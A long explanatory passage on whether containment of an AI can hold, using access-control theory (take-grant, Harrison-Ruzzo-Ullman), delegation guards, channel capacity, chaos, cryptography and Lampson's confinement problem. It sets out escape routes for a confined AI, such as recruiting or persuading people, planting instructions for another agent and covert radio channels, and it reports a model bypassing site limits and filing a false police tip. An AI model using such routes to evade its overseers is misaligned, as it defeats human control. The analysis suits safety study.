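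If the system also includes the temperature of the room next door, and neither the motor nor the cart affects it, then no sequence of commands can change that temperature. The agent would need another actuator to warm the room. As billjackson7 understands it, better commands in a linear system like this one get the agent to a target more efficiently but can't enlarge the reachable set, though they can in nonlinear systems.

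An agent's chance of reaching the missing ability depends on how many steps the path has and how many alternatives there are at each step. If it needs to complete five steps and each has an even chance of success, it reaches the end about 3% of the time. If it can try three independent ways of completing each step, each with an even chance, it reaches the end about 51% of the time. Both factors matter, though critics tend to focus on the alternatives and defenders on the number of steps. But the alternatives may not be independent. If the AI has no output channel, buying a camera, hacking one and asking for one all fail for the same reason.

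In a later post, *Interface bound agents #3*, billjackson7 asks whether anyone could construct a scenario in which widening the interface is impossible by definition, and leaves the question for later. The equation for the cart and the room is a small example, because it describes everything that can happen and includes no way to add an actuator. But this restriction is an assumption, and a real cart might affect the room by running into the thermostat.

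An AI could also do a great deal of harm without widening its interface. In the posts' example, an AI designs a virus and emails the design to a laboratory that synthesises it. The AI still has only email afterwards, so billjackson7 doesn't count this as escalation. If an author says that an AI without a laboratory can't make a virus, the objection that it would acquire one may be wrong, because the restriction may last indefinitely. But the author's conclusion would still be false, because the AI could get an existing laboratory to make the virus.

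### People and robots

The laboratory staff in that example supply physical means to an AI that has none. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind the website If Anyone Builds It, give people the same role in their reply to the objection that an AI is "only digital". They argue that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer, including getting other people to do things.

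Their examples involve AIs that made little effort. When OpenAI turned off its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers. The model had only flattered those users out of habit. Language models also planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model, without trying to, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that people will act on what an AI writes. They are weaker evidence that an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing, since the crowd at the parade wasn't carrying out anyone's plan.

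In *Interface bound agents #3*, billjackson7 doubts that an AI could control people as if by hypnosis. A conversation carries perhaps a few hundred bits per second in each direction, and from those the AI would have to learn enough about a person's brain to steer them for minutes, hours or days, despite other influences such as friends saying "stop". This is a reasonable objection to hypnosis, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on it. Someone who wants to be paid has a reason to keep working after the conversation ends, and the AI doesn't have to know much about their brain.

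An AI could also act physically through robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so an AI that wrote better software could make good use of existing robots. The AI might not have to hack them, because companies might put AIs in charge of fleets of robots, and the later a very capable AI arrives, the more robots there will be. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a superintelligence might not need robots if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

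Their reply assumes a computer with an internet connection, and it applies "so long as" the AI can interact with users or the wider internet. It therefore works well against an author who removes an AI's body but leaves its connection in place. It doesn't show how the AI on the isolated computer could gain the missing ability, because that AI has nobody to pay, trick or ask.

### A graph of who can get what

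Computer security has an exact version of premise 3. A right is a permission, such as permission to read a file or use a network. Roughly, a system is "safe" for a right if nobody who lacks the right can ever obtain it under the system's rules. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) noted in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that there were many stories of people breaking "secure" systems within hours. They blamed this partly on informal arguments, which may overlook something an adversary can exploit because even simple rules can interact in extremely complex ways.

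Their take-grant model represents a system as a graph. Some of its nodes are subjects, such as users and running programs, which can act. The others are objects, such as files, which can't. An arrow from one node to another shows which rights the first has over the second. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules by which a subject can change the graph:

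- **Take:** if the subject has the take right over a node, it can copy any right that this node has over a third node.
- **Grant:** if the subject has the grant right over a node, it can give this node any right that the subject itself has over a third node.
- **Create:** the subject can make a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** the subject can delete its own rights over a node.

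Objects can hold rights without being able to use them. For example, a folder that contains a network password holds the right to use the network, and anyone with the take right over the folder can copy that right.

Suppose an AI lacks permission to use a network. A human operator has that permission, and a folder connects the two. In the lines below, only the labels and the second node change.

```
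1.  AI --take--> folder <--grant-- operator --use--> network
2.  AI --take--> folder <--take--- operator --use--> network
3.  AI --take--> clerk  <--take--- operator --use--> network
```

In graph 1, the AI can get the right to use the network in two moves. The operator grants the folder that right by saving the password there, and the AI then takes the right from the folder.

In graph 2, the AI can never get the missing ability, even if the operator wants to help. Both can copy rights out of the folder, but neither can put any in. Creating new nodes doesn't help either. The AI could make a second folder with every right over it, but it has no way to give the operator access to that folder. Likewise, the operator has no way to give the AI access to a folder the operator creates.

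Graph 3 replaces the folder with a person, a clerk who lets both the AI and the operator copy any right the clerk has. The arrows are the same as in graph 2, but a clerk can be asked to do things:

1. The clerk creates an empty box, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The operator takes the grant right over the box from the clerk.
3. The operator grants the box the right to use the network.
4. The clerk takes this right from the box.
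5. The AI takes it from the clerk.

Bishop states the general result behind this example. If two subjects cooperate and either has a take or grant right over the other, rights can pass between them in both directions. A group of subjects linked in this way is an "island", and every member can get any right that another member has. A right can pass between islands only across a "bridge" through passive objects, and only certain sequences of arrows form a bridge. For example, a take arrow and a grant arrow that meet at a folder form one, but two take arrows that meet there don't. Together with similar conditions for the two ends of the path, this gives a complete test of whether a right can get from one node to another. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

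An author who wants an enforced restriction can therefore describe the measures that keep the AI off the network, as Graph 2 does, instead of just calling them "security measures". A reader can then check the description. Graph 3 shows what Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, which is that one cooperative person in the middle can undo the restriction.

### People who would refuse

The test for sharing assumes that everyone cooperates, including the operator and the clerk, but many operators wouldn't do whatever the AI asked. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) suggests deleting "reliable" subjects before testing a system. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe" whenever somebody can give a right away. If the operator is deleted from graph 1, nobody left has the right to use the network, so the AI can't get it.

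Whether a person belongs in the graph depends on what the AI can offer or threaten. A critic who believes almost anybody can be paid, blackmailed or tricked will think very few people can justifiably be removed. An author who removes the operator should give a reason, such as that the operator never receives messages from the AI.

Deletion also hides the possibility of theft. In Bishop's example, Alice has a key to a vault of secret documents and leaves it in her locked desk. Bobby, the chief of building security, has a master key to the desks. He isn't allowed to read the documents, but he can open Alice's desk, copy her key and read them whenever he likes. He can do this even if Alice is perfectly reliable, because he has something like the take right over her. Deleting Alice from the graph would also delete her key, so we would miss the problem.

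Bishop therefore uses a separate test for stealing, in which everyone who has the right at the start stays in the graph but never grants it to anyone. Under this test, the AI in graph 1 can't steal network access, because nobody has the take right over the operator. If the operator's passwords were in an app that the AI could open, the AI would have the take right and wouldn't need to ask.

### Why no method works for every system

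The take-grant model has four fixed rules, but real systems have many different kinds. The model of Harrison and colleagues allows many more by letting designers write their own rules, called commands. It records rights in a table, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a list of simple operations, which enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would enter the right in a cell that didn't already contain it.

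Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and starting table. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The proof represents the tape as a row of subjects, one for each cell, and each subject owns the next. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state.

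Each move of the machine then becomes a command. Suppose a machine in state *q* reads the symbol X, replaces it with Y, moves left and enters state *p*. The matching command checks for *q* and X in one subject's cell of the table, deletes them, adds Y there and adds *p* to the cell of the subject to its left. If the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether this will ever happen, so none can decide for every such system whether it is safe.

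Undecidability means that no single method can determine, for every system, whether it is safe. Each system is still either safe or unsafe, and one whose commands only delete rights is obviously safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar of the usual kind, but people can write a grammar for a particular language and prove it unambiguous.

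Designers can also choose rules that make the question answerable. The take-grant model allows unlimited creation of new nodes and still has a fast test. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable in systems where users control access to their own files. For one well-known scheme, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size. Bishop reports that Harrison and Ruzzo later found that the question remains undecidable even if nothing can ever be deleted and each command makes only two checks, but becomes decidable if each command makes only one.

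Every real computer limits the number of subjects and objects, and such a limit also makes the question decidable, though not necessarily easy. A table with ten rows, ten columns and four possible rights has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, a number with 121 digits. Harrison and colleagues proved that deciding safety when no new subjects or objects can be created belongs to a class of problems that probably take exponential time in the worst case.

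They also found that, in systems where each command does only one thing, anyone who knows a way to leak a right can prove it with a list of steps that never has to be very long. With four rights, three subjects and ten objects, the list needs at most 177 commands before the one that leaks the right. There are probably no equally short proofs that such systems are safe in general. Similarly, a critic of a restricted case needs only one path that works, while a defender has to rule out all of them.

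Neither result settles whether Luuk is right to reject the Universal Exploitability Premise, the claim that every complex system has a fatal flaw. A critic can't derive the premise from undecidability, because some complex systems are provably safe. But a defender who describes a system too complicated for anyone to check can't prove that the system is safe.

### Privileges that can only shrink

Another way to get a proof is to forbid agents from passing on anything they don't have. Two recent designs for AI agents do this. *DelegateGuard* (2026) deals with agents built on large language models that hand parts of a task to other agents. A trusted program turns the user's authorisation into a first grant, which specifies the purpose, the permitted operations, where data may go and how many times agents may delegate. Each delegation may narrow the grant but never add to it, so if the first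 grant doesn't include network access, no later grant can include it.

*CAPMAS* (2026) follows a similar principle, under which an agent at the end of a chain may use only the privileges that every participant in the chain has. Suppose a user may read a calendar, send email and make payments, the user's assistant may only read the calendar and send email, and a helper may only send email and make payments. The helper can then only send email for this task.

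These rules prevent an agent from gaining X through delegation, but not from getting someone who has X to use it. *DelegateGuard* describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which another party induces an agent to misuse its legitimate authority, for instance through text the agent was asked to read. An AI without network access might leave instructions in a document for an agent that has access. The outcome then happens even though the restriction holds, as with the virus design sent to a laboratory. *DelegateGuard* tries to block this with a monitor outside the language model that checks every operation that moves data, such as an upload or email.

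Popular software for building agents often has no such monitor. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested agent frameworks on the assumption that an attacker might take over the model. A default set-up failed against all four main threats the paper considered. Three of four popular frameworks came with no confinement, and the fourth came with only partial confinement. The paper argues that the underlying mistake is letting the model decide what it is authorised to do. An author who describes this kind of restriction has given the AI a rule to follow, and a critic can reasonably ask what happens if the AI doesn't follow it.

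### What the proofs assume

Bishop distinguishes a safe model from a secure system. A system is secure only if its model is safe and it implements that model correctly. Because correct implementation is so hard to prove, researchers publish far more analyses of safety. For graph 2, the proof that the AI can't get network access is about a diagram with four nodes and three arrows. It applies to a real office only if the office has no way to transfer the access right that is not shown in the diagram.

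An agent can also get information without gaining any rights. In another of Bishop's examples, Cathy sits behind Alice at work, and a partition normally blocks her view. When someone removes the partition for repairs, Cathy can read the secret documents over Alice's shoulder. Bishop adds a second set of rules for such cases, using dashed arrows to show possible flows of information. But whoever draws the graph can't know to add the dashed arrow unless they know the partition is missing.

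If the test finds a path in an incomplete graph, adding the missing arrows won't remove it, because extra arrows never take away a move, but one more arrow can change the answer when the test finds no path. The model is therefore more dependable for finding flaws than for ruling them out. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, uses an extended version of the model to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and work out how to fix them.

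In graph 2, the operator might read the network password aloud near a microphone that the AI has access to. The AI would then have the password, even though the proof would still be valid. The graph for the AI on the isolated computer is simpler. The AI is a single node with no arrows to or from anything else, so one line is enough to prove that it can never use a network. Anyone who expects the AI to get out has to name an arrow that the author left off, such as one for the radio signals that an ordinary processor can give off as it runs.

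## Which limits does intelligence not remove?

An enforced restriction is only as strong as its barrier, but some restrictions need no barrier. A thought experiment doesn't need a guard to stop an AI from reading a letter from a blank sheet of paper, because there is nothing on the paper to read. Information theory and physics set several limits of this kind, which apply to every agent, however intelligent. But each limit holds only under certain conditions, and an agent may be able to change them.

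### What a channel can carry

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably. For the standard kind of random noise, it is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the channel carries, in hertz), and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. A better code may bring the actual rate closer to that limit, but no code can exceed it without causing errors.

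Because of the logarithm, doubling the signal on the telephone line adds only about 10% to its capacity. The logarithm also means that a weak signal can carry more than one might expect. Suppose the isolated computer's processor gives off radio signals a million times weaker than the background noise, spread over a bandwidth of a million hertz. The capacity is then about 1.4 bits per second. Somebody outside would have to be listening and know the code, but an author couldn't say that the signal was too faint to carry anything.

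The data processing inequality is about what an agent can do with a signal once it has arrived. Suppose that the true state of the world, X, produces a sensor reading, Y, and that the AI works out an estimate, Z, from the reading alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. In plain words, thinking about a reading can't put information into it that wasn't there. billjackson7 combines the two results. A sensor delivers at most C bits per second about the world, so an estimate based on that sensor can't gain information any faster.

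A sound recording that samples air pressure *f* times a second can capture frequencies up to *f*/2. At one sample per second, an AI could follow slow Morse code. At 100 samples per second, it could follow fast Morse code but not speech, which lies mostly between 300 and 3,400 hertz. At 8,000 samples per second, it would hear speech about as well as people do on the telephone.

The inequality limits what an AI can learn from the reading alone, but the AI can also use what it already knows or finds out elsewhere. If a sensor reports only whether an office light was on at midnight, the AI can't work out from that one bit which of eight employees stayed late, because picking one out of eight takes three bits. But if the AI has seen the rota and knows that only Ann could have been there, it can infer from the same bit that Ann stayed late.

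The theorems also don't limit how large an effect a single bit can have. If engineers have agreed to open a dam whenever the AI outputs a 1, one bit is enough to flood a valley. An author who wants to show that an AI is harmless because its output channel is narrow also has to say what people do with the output.

### A robot that runs out of time

billjackson7 uses a robot to show what a narrow channel can rule out. The robot has to arrange 10 objects in particular squares of an 8-by-8 grid. Each square has a row and a column, and each of those takes 3 bits to specify, so the whole arrangement takes 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 bits. The controller can send one bit per second and therefore needs at least 60 seconds. But a vibration makes the objects drift off their squares within about 10 seconds. The first objects will have moved long before the controller has said where the last ones go, and being more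 intelligent won't help it.

A clever controller could shorten the message a little. Since no two objects can share a square, 59 bits are enough, or 38 if the objects are interchangeable. But the controller can send only 10 bits in 10 seconds, which is enough to distinguish 1,024 arrangements. Even with interchangeable objects, there are more than 150 billion possible arrangements.

This assumes that the robot has no information of its own about the target. If it had 16 arrangements stored in memory, the controller could use 4 bits to pick one and have six seconds left. The limit applies only to information that has to cross the channel, so an author who uses it should say that the robot has no such memory.

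Suppose the controller gets a channel that carries 10 bits per second. The full 60 bits then take 6 seconds, and the task becomes possible if the arm is quick enough. A rubber mat that stopped the vibration would also work, even with the old channel. The controller might get either of these by asking. The request "please give me a faster connection" has 34 characters, counting spaces. At 5 bits per character, the controller could send it over the old channel in under three minutes to any engineer who reads the commands as text, and vibration would not undo the message while it was being sent.

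So the theorem proves that no agent can do this task through this channel, but not that the agent will always have the same channel. An author who appeals to channel capacity has derived one restriction (the robot can't arrange the objects) from another (its channel carries one bit per second). The derivation is mathematically certain, but the restriction on the channel may still be a starting restriction, and the critic can question whether it will last.

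A wartime story told by billjackson7, who warns that it may be apocryphal, has the same structure. German submarines had to surface to send radio messages, so their crews recorded the messages and transmitted them at high speed. Allied operators, who wrote signals down by hand as they heard them, couldn't keep up until they began recording the bursts and playing them back slowly. The change in equipment let them follow the messages without becoming any cleverer at listening.

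Capacity is also a rate, so a low-capacity channel would prevent an AI from juggling but not from doing the many tasks that have no deadline, such as writing letters. At one bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits in a day, enough for nearly 3,000 words at 5 bits per character.

### Chaos and prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, look for a comparable limit on prediction. They imagine a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as it likes, bound only by the laws of physics. It would still struggle to predict chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. No instrument is perfectly precise, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty about the position and motion of every atom. Heninger and Johnson argue that this atomic uncertainty can make visible motion unpredictable in a surprisingly short time.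 Their standard example is the weather. They write that after about 10 days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

If the error in forecasting a chaotic system starts at *e* and doubles every *T* hours, the forecast is good for *T* log₂(*E*/*e*) hours, where *E* is the error at which it becomes useless. Each halving of the initial error adds *T* hours. If *T* is 40 hours, instruments that are about a thousand times more accurate (ten halvings) extend the forecast by 400 hours, or about 17 days.

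In this model, forecasts can always be extended, but the measurement precision required rises very steeply. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere does have a final limit. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger ones, so each halving of the measurement error adds less forecast time than the one before. If the first halving added 40 hours, the next 20, the next 10, and so on, no amount of measurement would add more than 80 hours in total.

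Some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. For example, past records show how often it rains in Paris in June, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next June. For some systems even the averages drift unpredictably, and Heninger and Johnson count those as harder cases.

One commenter on the post argued that unpredictability places no useful limit on what a superintelligence can do, because prediction is only one way to get a result. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so they build houses that cope with whatever comes. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long either, but keeps the ball in the part of the table where the flippers can control it. Another commenter thought that a sensible person would ask an AI for plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable.

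An agent that keeps measuring can manage with very short forecasts. Suppose it wants to keep a ball within 8 millimetres of a target, can measure the ball's position to within 1 millimetre, and faces an error that doubles every second. One measurement is enough for three seconds, by which time the error has grown from 1 millimetre to 8. If the agent measures and corrects every two seconds, it can keep the ball within range indefinitely. Each doubling adds one bit of uncertainty, so the agent has to receive at least one bit per second about the ball and send corrections at least as fast. At lower rates, the error grows faster than the agent can correct it, as happened with the robot's controller.

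Chaos can even be useful to such an agent, because a slight push now may have a large effect later. But everybody else's pushes have large effects too, so the agent has to stay in contact with the system. For instance, an AI on Earth couldn't play pinball on Mars. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between the planets, so the ball would drop before the AI knew it was moving. If the AI could send a copy of itself to Mars, the copy could play without this delay.

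An author can therefore use chaos to explain why an AI cannot make a forecast, but not why it cannot carry out a plan, unless the thought experiment also prevents the AI from checking the plan's progress. This matters most for manipulation. Heninger and Johnson suggest that people would be harder to control with precision if some of their behaviour is inherently unpredictable. They report that single neurons can behave chaotically, but leave open how far this is true of the whole brain. Like billjackson7's doubts about hypnosis, such unpredictability is little obstacle to an AI that pays people to work for it.

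### Where is the ceiling?

Hurricane forecasters have tried to estimate the limit on prediction, if there is one. In *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, Landsea and Cangialosi (2018) examined the record of the US National Hurricane Center, where they both worked. The average error of its three-day forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position had fallen from about 300 nautical miles in 1990 to about 100 (185 kilometres) in 2016, but progress seemed to have slowed or stopped between 2012 and 2016.

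Landsea and Cangialosi compared these errors with a limit projected from the errors of 12-hour forecasts, using an earlier estimate that small errors in a storm's track double about every 40 hours. The limit was only slightly below the errors forecasters had already achieved, and on the long-term trend forecasters would reach it within five seasons. If errors in the Atlantic doubled every 30 hours instead, forecasters might have reached it already. Landsea and Cangialosi cautioned that five years of data were too few for a meaningful statistical test, and that forecasters had already beaten most of the older estimates of the limit, including one of about 120 nautical miles at three days.

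Forecasters have now gone well past the new estimate too. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced that the company's AI model could forecast a cyclone three days ahead as accurately, on average, as earlier models could two days ahead, a gain that usually takes about a decade. The model's three-day position error for recent storms was around 100 kilometres. The comparison with 185 kilometres is rough because the storms were different, but the gap is much too wide for the limit to have been just below the old errors. Cangialosi co-wrote the paper reporting the result. Meares (2025), in *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, describes a hurricane specialist who had once written that path prediction might have reached its limits, and who called an early version of the model potentially revolutionary.

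The model has also done well on storms that formed after it was trained. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would come ashore in the western Florida Panhandle, and it did.

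Zhou and Toth (2020), in *On the Prospects for Improved Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*, state the general principle that even with a perfect model, the error in the initial data controls how far ahead anyone can forecast. Calculating that limit requires knowing how small the initial error could be and how fast it grows. Landsea and Cangialosi's estimate was too pessimistic because of their assumptions about both. They thought 12-hour errors were unlikely to fall much without better observations of where storms start, and they took the doubling time from studies of the weather models of the day.

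DeepMind's model didn't need finer observations. It works from data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, 100 times coarser than traditional models use, and Google DeepMind says nobody yet fully understands why it does so well at this resolution. It learns from thousands of past storms instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. By the data processing inequality, whatever it gets right must come from the current observations and the historical record, so the older methods had failed to extract information that was already there. We therefore can't infer how close the best current method is to the limit of what the data contain just from knowing that the limit exists.

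Chaos still limits forecasts. If errors double every 40 hours, forecasting one day further ahead requires reducing the initial error by about a third, and forecasting 30 days further ahead requires reducing it by a factor of 260,000. The model also produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm because it can't predict which one will happen. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

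An author who relies on chaos to limit an AI should set the limit well beyond what current forecasts can achieve. The author can safely assume that an AI can't predict where a hurricane will be on a particular day next year. But an assumption in 2018 that no AI would ever forecast four days ahead as accurately as the best three-day forecasts of the time would have been wrong within eight years.

### Missing information and hard problems

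Thought experiments about AI often include something the AI cannot read, such as a password or its operators' private messages. Whether that restriction needs guarding depends on how the secret is protected.

A one-time pad protects a message by denying an eavesdropper the information needed to recover it. The sender adds a random key to the message, letter by letter, and the receiver subtracts it again. If A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on, starting again from A after Z, the key DKV turns the message YES into BON. An eavesdropper who sees BON could try every possible key, but while DKV would give YES, OOP would give NAY, and every other three-letter message also has exactly one key that produces it. All the keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing from BON except that the message has three letters. More computing power would only let the eavesdropper list all the three-letter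 messages faster.

A one-time pad makes a coded message impossible to decipher without the key, provided the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If the sender uses the key twice, an eavesdropper can subtract one coded message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two originals. The pad also doesn't stop an AI from finding the key on someone's desk or asking the receiver what the message said.

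Few people use one-time pads, because they would have to exchange a secret key as long as all their messages combined. Ordinary encryption uses short keys. A long coded message then usually fits only one sensible original, so an eavesdropper has enough information to recover it but is stopped by the amount of work required. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, requires a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a secret shortcut for the owner of the key. People have found only a handful of mathematical problems that seem to work, and their hardness is a conjecture. The post adds that too few people have studied even the older problems to be certain that no good attack remains.

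The history of HAWK shows how such a conjecture can fail. HAWK was a candidate for a US digital signature standard, designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK's security depended on the difficulty of working out how to turn one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, into another. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

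Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher, who was not an expert on lattices, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they hadn't settled whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. One copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible, but another found the symmetry and worked out how to use it.

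The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, experts had expected key recovery to take 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attack needs 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. At a billion steps per second, that reduces the time from 585 years to under five minutes. (Real steps are slower, and the demonstration takes a few hours according to Cryptography Engineering.) Recovering larger keys is still infeasible, and the designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size. But longer keys would have spoiled HAWK's efficiency, which was its selling point. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public.

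HAWK's weakness was already there throughout the two years of review, and according to Cryptography Engineering, the attack used only well-known tools, applied more thoroughly. An author who wrote in June 2026 that an AI couldn't forge a HAWK signature was predicting that no AI would find a shortcut, a prediction that isn't needed for a one-time pad.

Other systems have held up better. The same model improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Its first runs produced messages saying there was nothing easy to find, and it made progress only after a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. But it works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attacker first has to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it poses no practical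 threat. Cryptography Engineering expects ciphers of this type to last, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle.

Research can also raise confidence that some problems are hard while lowering it for others. In late November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said that one paper lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with extra structure, on which two new encryption standards rely, and that the other three raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

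Days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers.

The difference between the two kinds of secrecy grows over time. The US National Security Agency warns, in a statement quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An AI could also store a message it can't read today and might decrypt it next year with a better algorithm, even if the sender has switched to stronger encryption by then. But if the sender used a one-time pad and both sides destroyed their copies of the key, the AI can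 keep the message indefinitely and learn nothing from it. The pad is therefore the better choice for a story in which the AI must never read something.

### The energy cost of computing

Physics can make some hard problems practically impossible to solve by a particular method. One of Anthropic's lattice papers describes an attack that would run on a quantum computer. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the computer would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits (quantum bits). That is about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No agent will ever build this computer, though an agent with a better algorithm wouldn't need it.

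Energy sets a limit too. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Suppose an AI searches for a key by trying every possibility, and each try erases just one bit. Trying all the 128-bit keys would take about as much energy as the world's electricity supply provides in three days. Trying all the 256-bit keys would take about three trillion times the energy the sun will give off in its lifetime. Computers that run colder or erase fewer bits could reduce these figures, though hardly by enough to matter for the longer key. Again, the limit applies to trying every key, and the attack on HAWK succeeded because it didn't have to do that.

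For most other purposes, the physical limits are too far away to restrict anybody. Current AI chips use about a trillionth of a joule for each arithmetic operation, a few hundred million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could become hundreds of thousands of times more efficient before reaching that limit. An author who wants the AI to have only a little computing power can't rely on physics to restrict it, and has to include somebody in the story who enforces the cap.

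## How well do physical isolation and resource caps hold?

Physical isolation and resource caps need an enforcer, a person or organisation that maintains them. An unplugged network cable restricts an AI only until somebody plugs it back in, and a $1,000 budget restricts it only if nobody gives it more money. How long these restrictions last depends partly on how strong the barrier is and partly on how long the enforcer wants to keep it.

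### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't transmit information to any program except the one that called it. Suppose a customer gives financial records to a tax program that a stranger wrote. The customer wants a completed tax return but doesn't want the stranger to learn anything from the records.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* accepts that a working program may stop working when confined, and that a misbehaving one may get stuck. But it requires confinement to prevent every program from leaking information, whatever the program's author intended. A method that confines only known programs therefore doesn't solve the problem, which is why the problem matters for AIs that nobody has built yet.

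Forbidding a program to contact any other program is rarely practical, because even opening a file requires the operating system's help. Lampson therefore allows a confined program to call other programs, as long as each of them is either confined too or trusted. The operating system can't be confined, since it does the confining, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help another program leak them.

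Even a trustworthy operating system can leak information by accident. Any effect a program has on its surroundings could carry information to someone who can observe and interpret it. To confine the program perfectly, a designer has to find all of these effects, including the ones nobody built for communication. Lampson thought this was possible but noted that an operating system has surprisingly many of these effects. Researchers have since demonstrated many unintended channels.

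Lampson also warned that a leak usually leaves no sign. A year without a detected leak is therefore weak evidence that a restriction has held. Operators can be slow to notice even visible actions. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic took more than two months to discover that one of its models had submitted a false tip to a police website.

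The exception for the caller matters more for an AI than for a tax program. A tax program can do little harm by revealing financial records to the customer who already owns them. An AI's callers are its operators, who correspond to the slow-thinking masters in Vinge's example, and his prisoner gets out by giving those masters helpful advice. An AI described only as "perfectly confined" could therefore meet Lampson's definition, leaking nothing to outsiders, and still persuade someone to release it.

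### What imperfect isolation achieves

Physical isolation can make many things much harder for an AI even if some information gets out. Suppose an AI runs on a computer with no network connection, and each day a clerk carries one printed page out of the room and brings one page of replies back.

At 3,000 characters and 5 bits per character, the daily page limits the AI to sending 15,000 bits a day. If the AI's program and data fill a terabyte, copying itself out this way would take about 1.5 million years. But it can send a request for help, or a short set of instructions, on the first day. This kind of isolation is therefore a good reason to assume that the AI can't move to another computer by itself, but not that it can't influence anyone.

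The delay also slows the AI's feedback. Suppose it needs 200 attempts to find a flaw in a distant computer and must see each result before planning the next attempt. This would take just over three minutes over a network at one attempt per second, but 200 days at one page a day, and the clerk would have 200 chances to become suspicious of the pages. The AI could avoid most of this delay if it had a copy of the computer's software to practise on, so an author who relies on slow feedback should say what the AI has stored.

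Isolation also forces the AI to work through a small number of people. If one stranger in 10,000 would help an AI that asked, an AI that could write to a million strangers would find about 100 helpers. If it could reach only ten members of staff, each as likely to help as a stranger, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding even one helper. The staff might become more willing after years of working with the AI, and they have the keys to the building. But a company can carefully choose, train and supervise such a small group.

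### Isolation against usefulness

Several commenters on *isolated ai with no chat whatsoever* thought a sealed AI that nobody communicates with would be pointless. But one of them added that if people could see what the AI was doing, they would be just as vulnerable as if it could send them messages.

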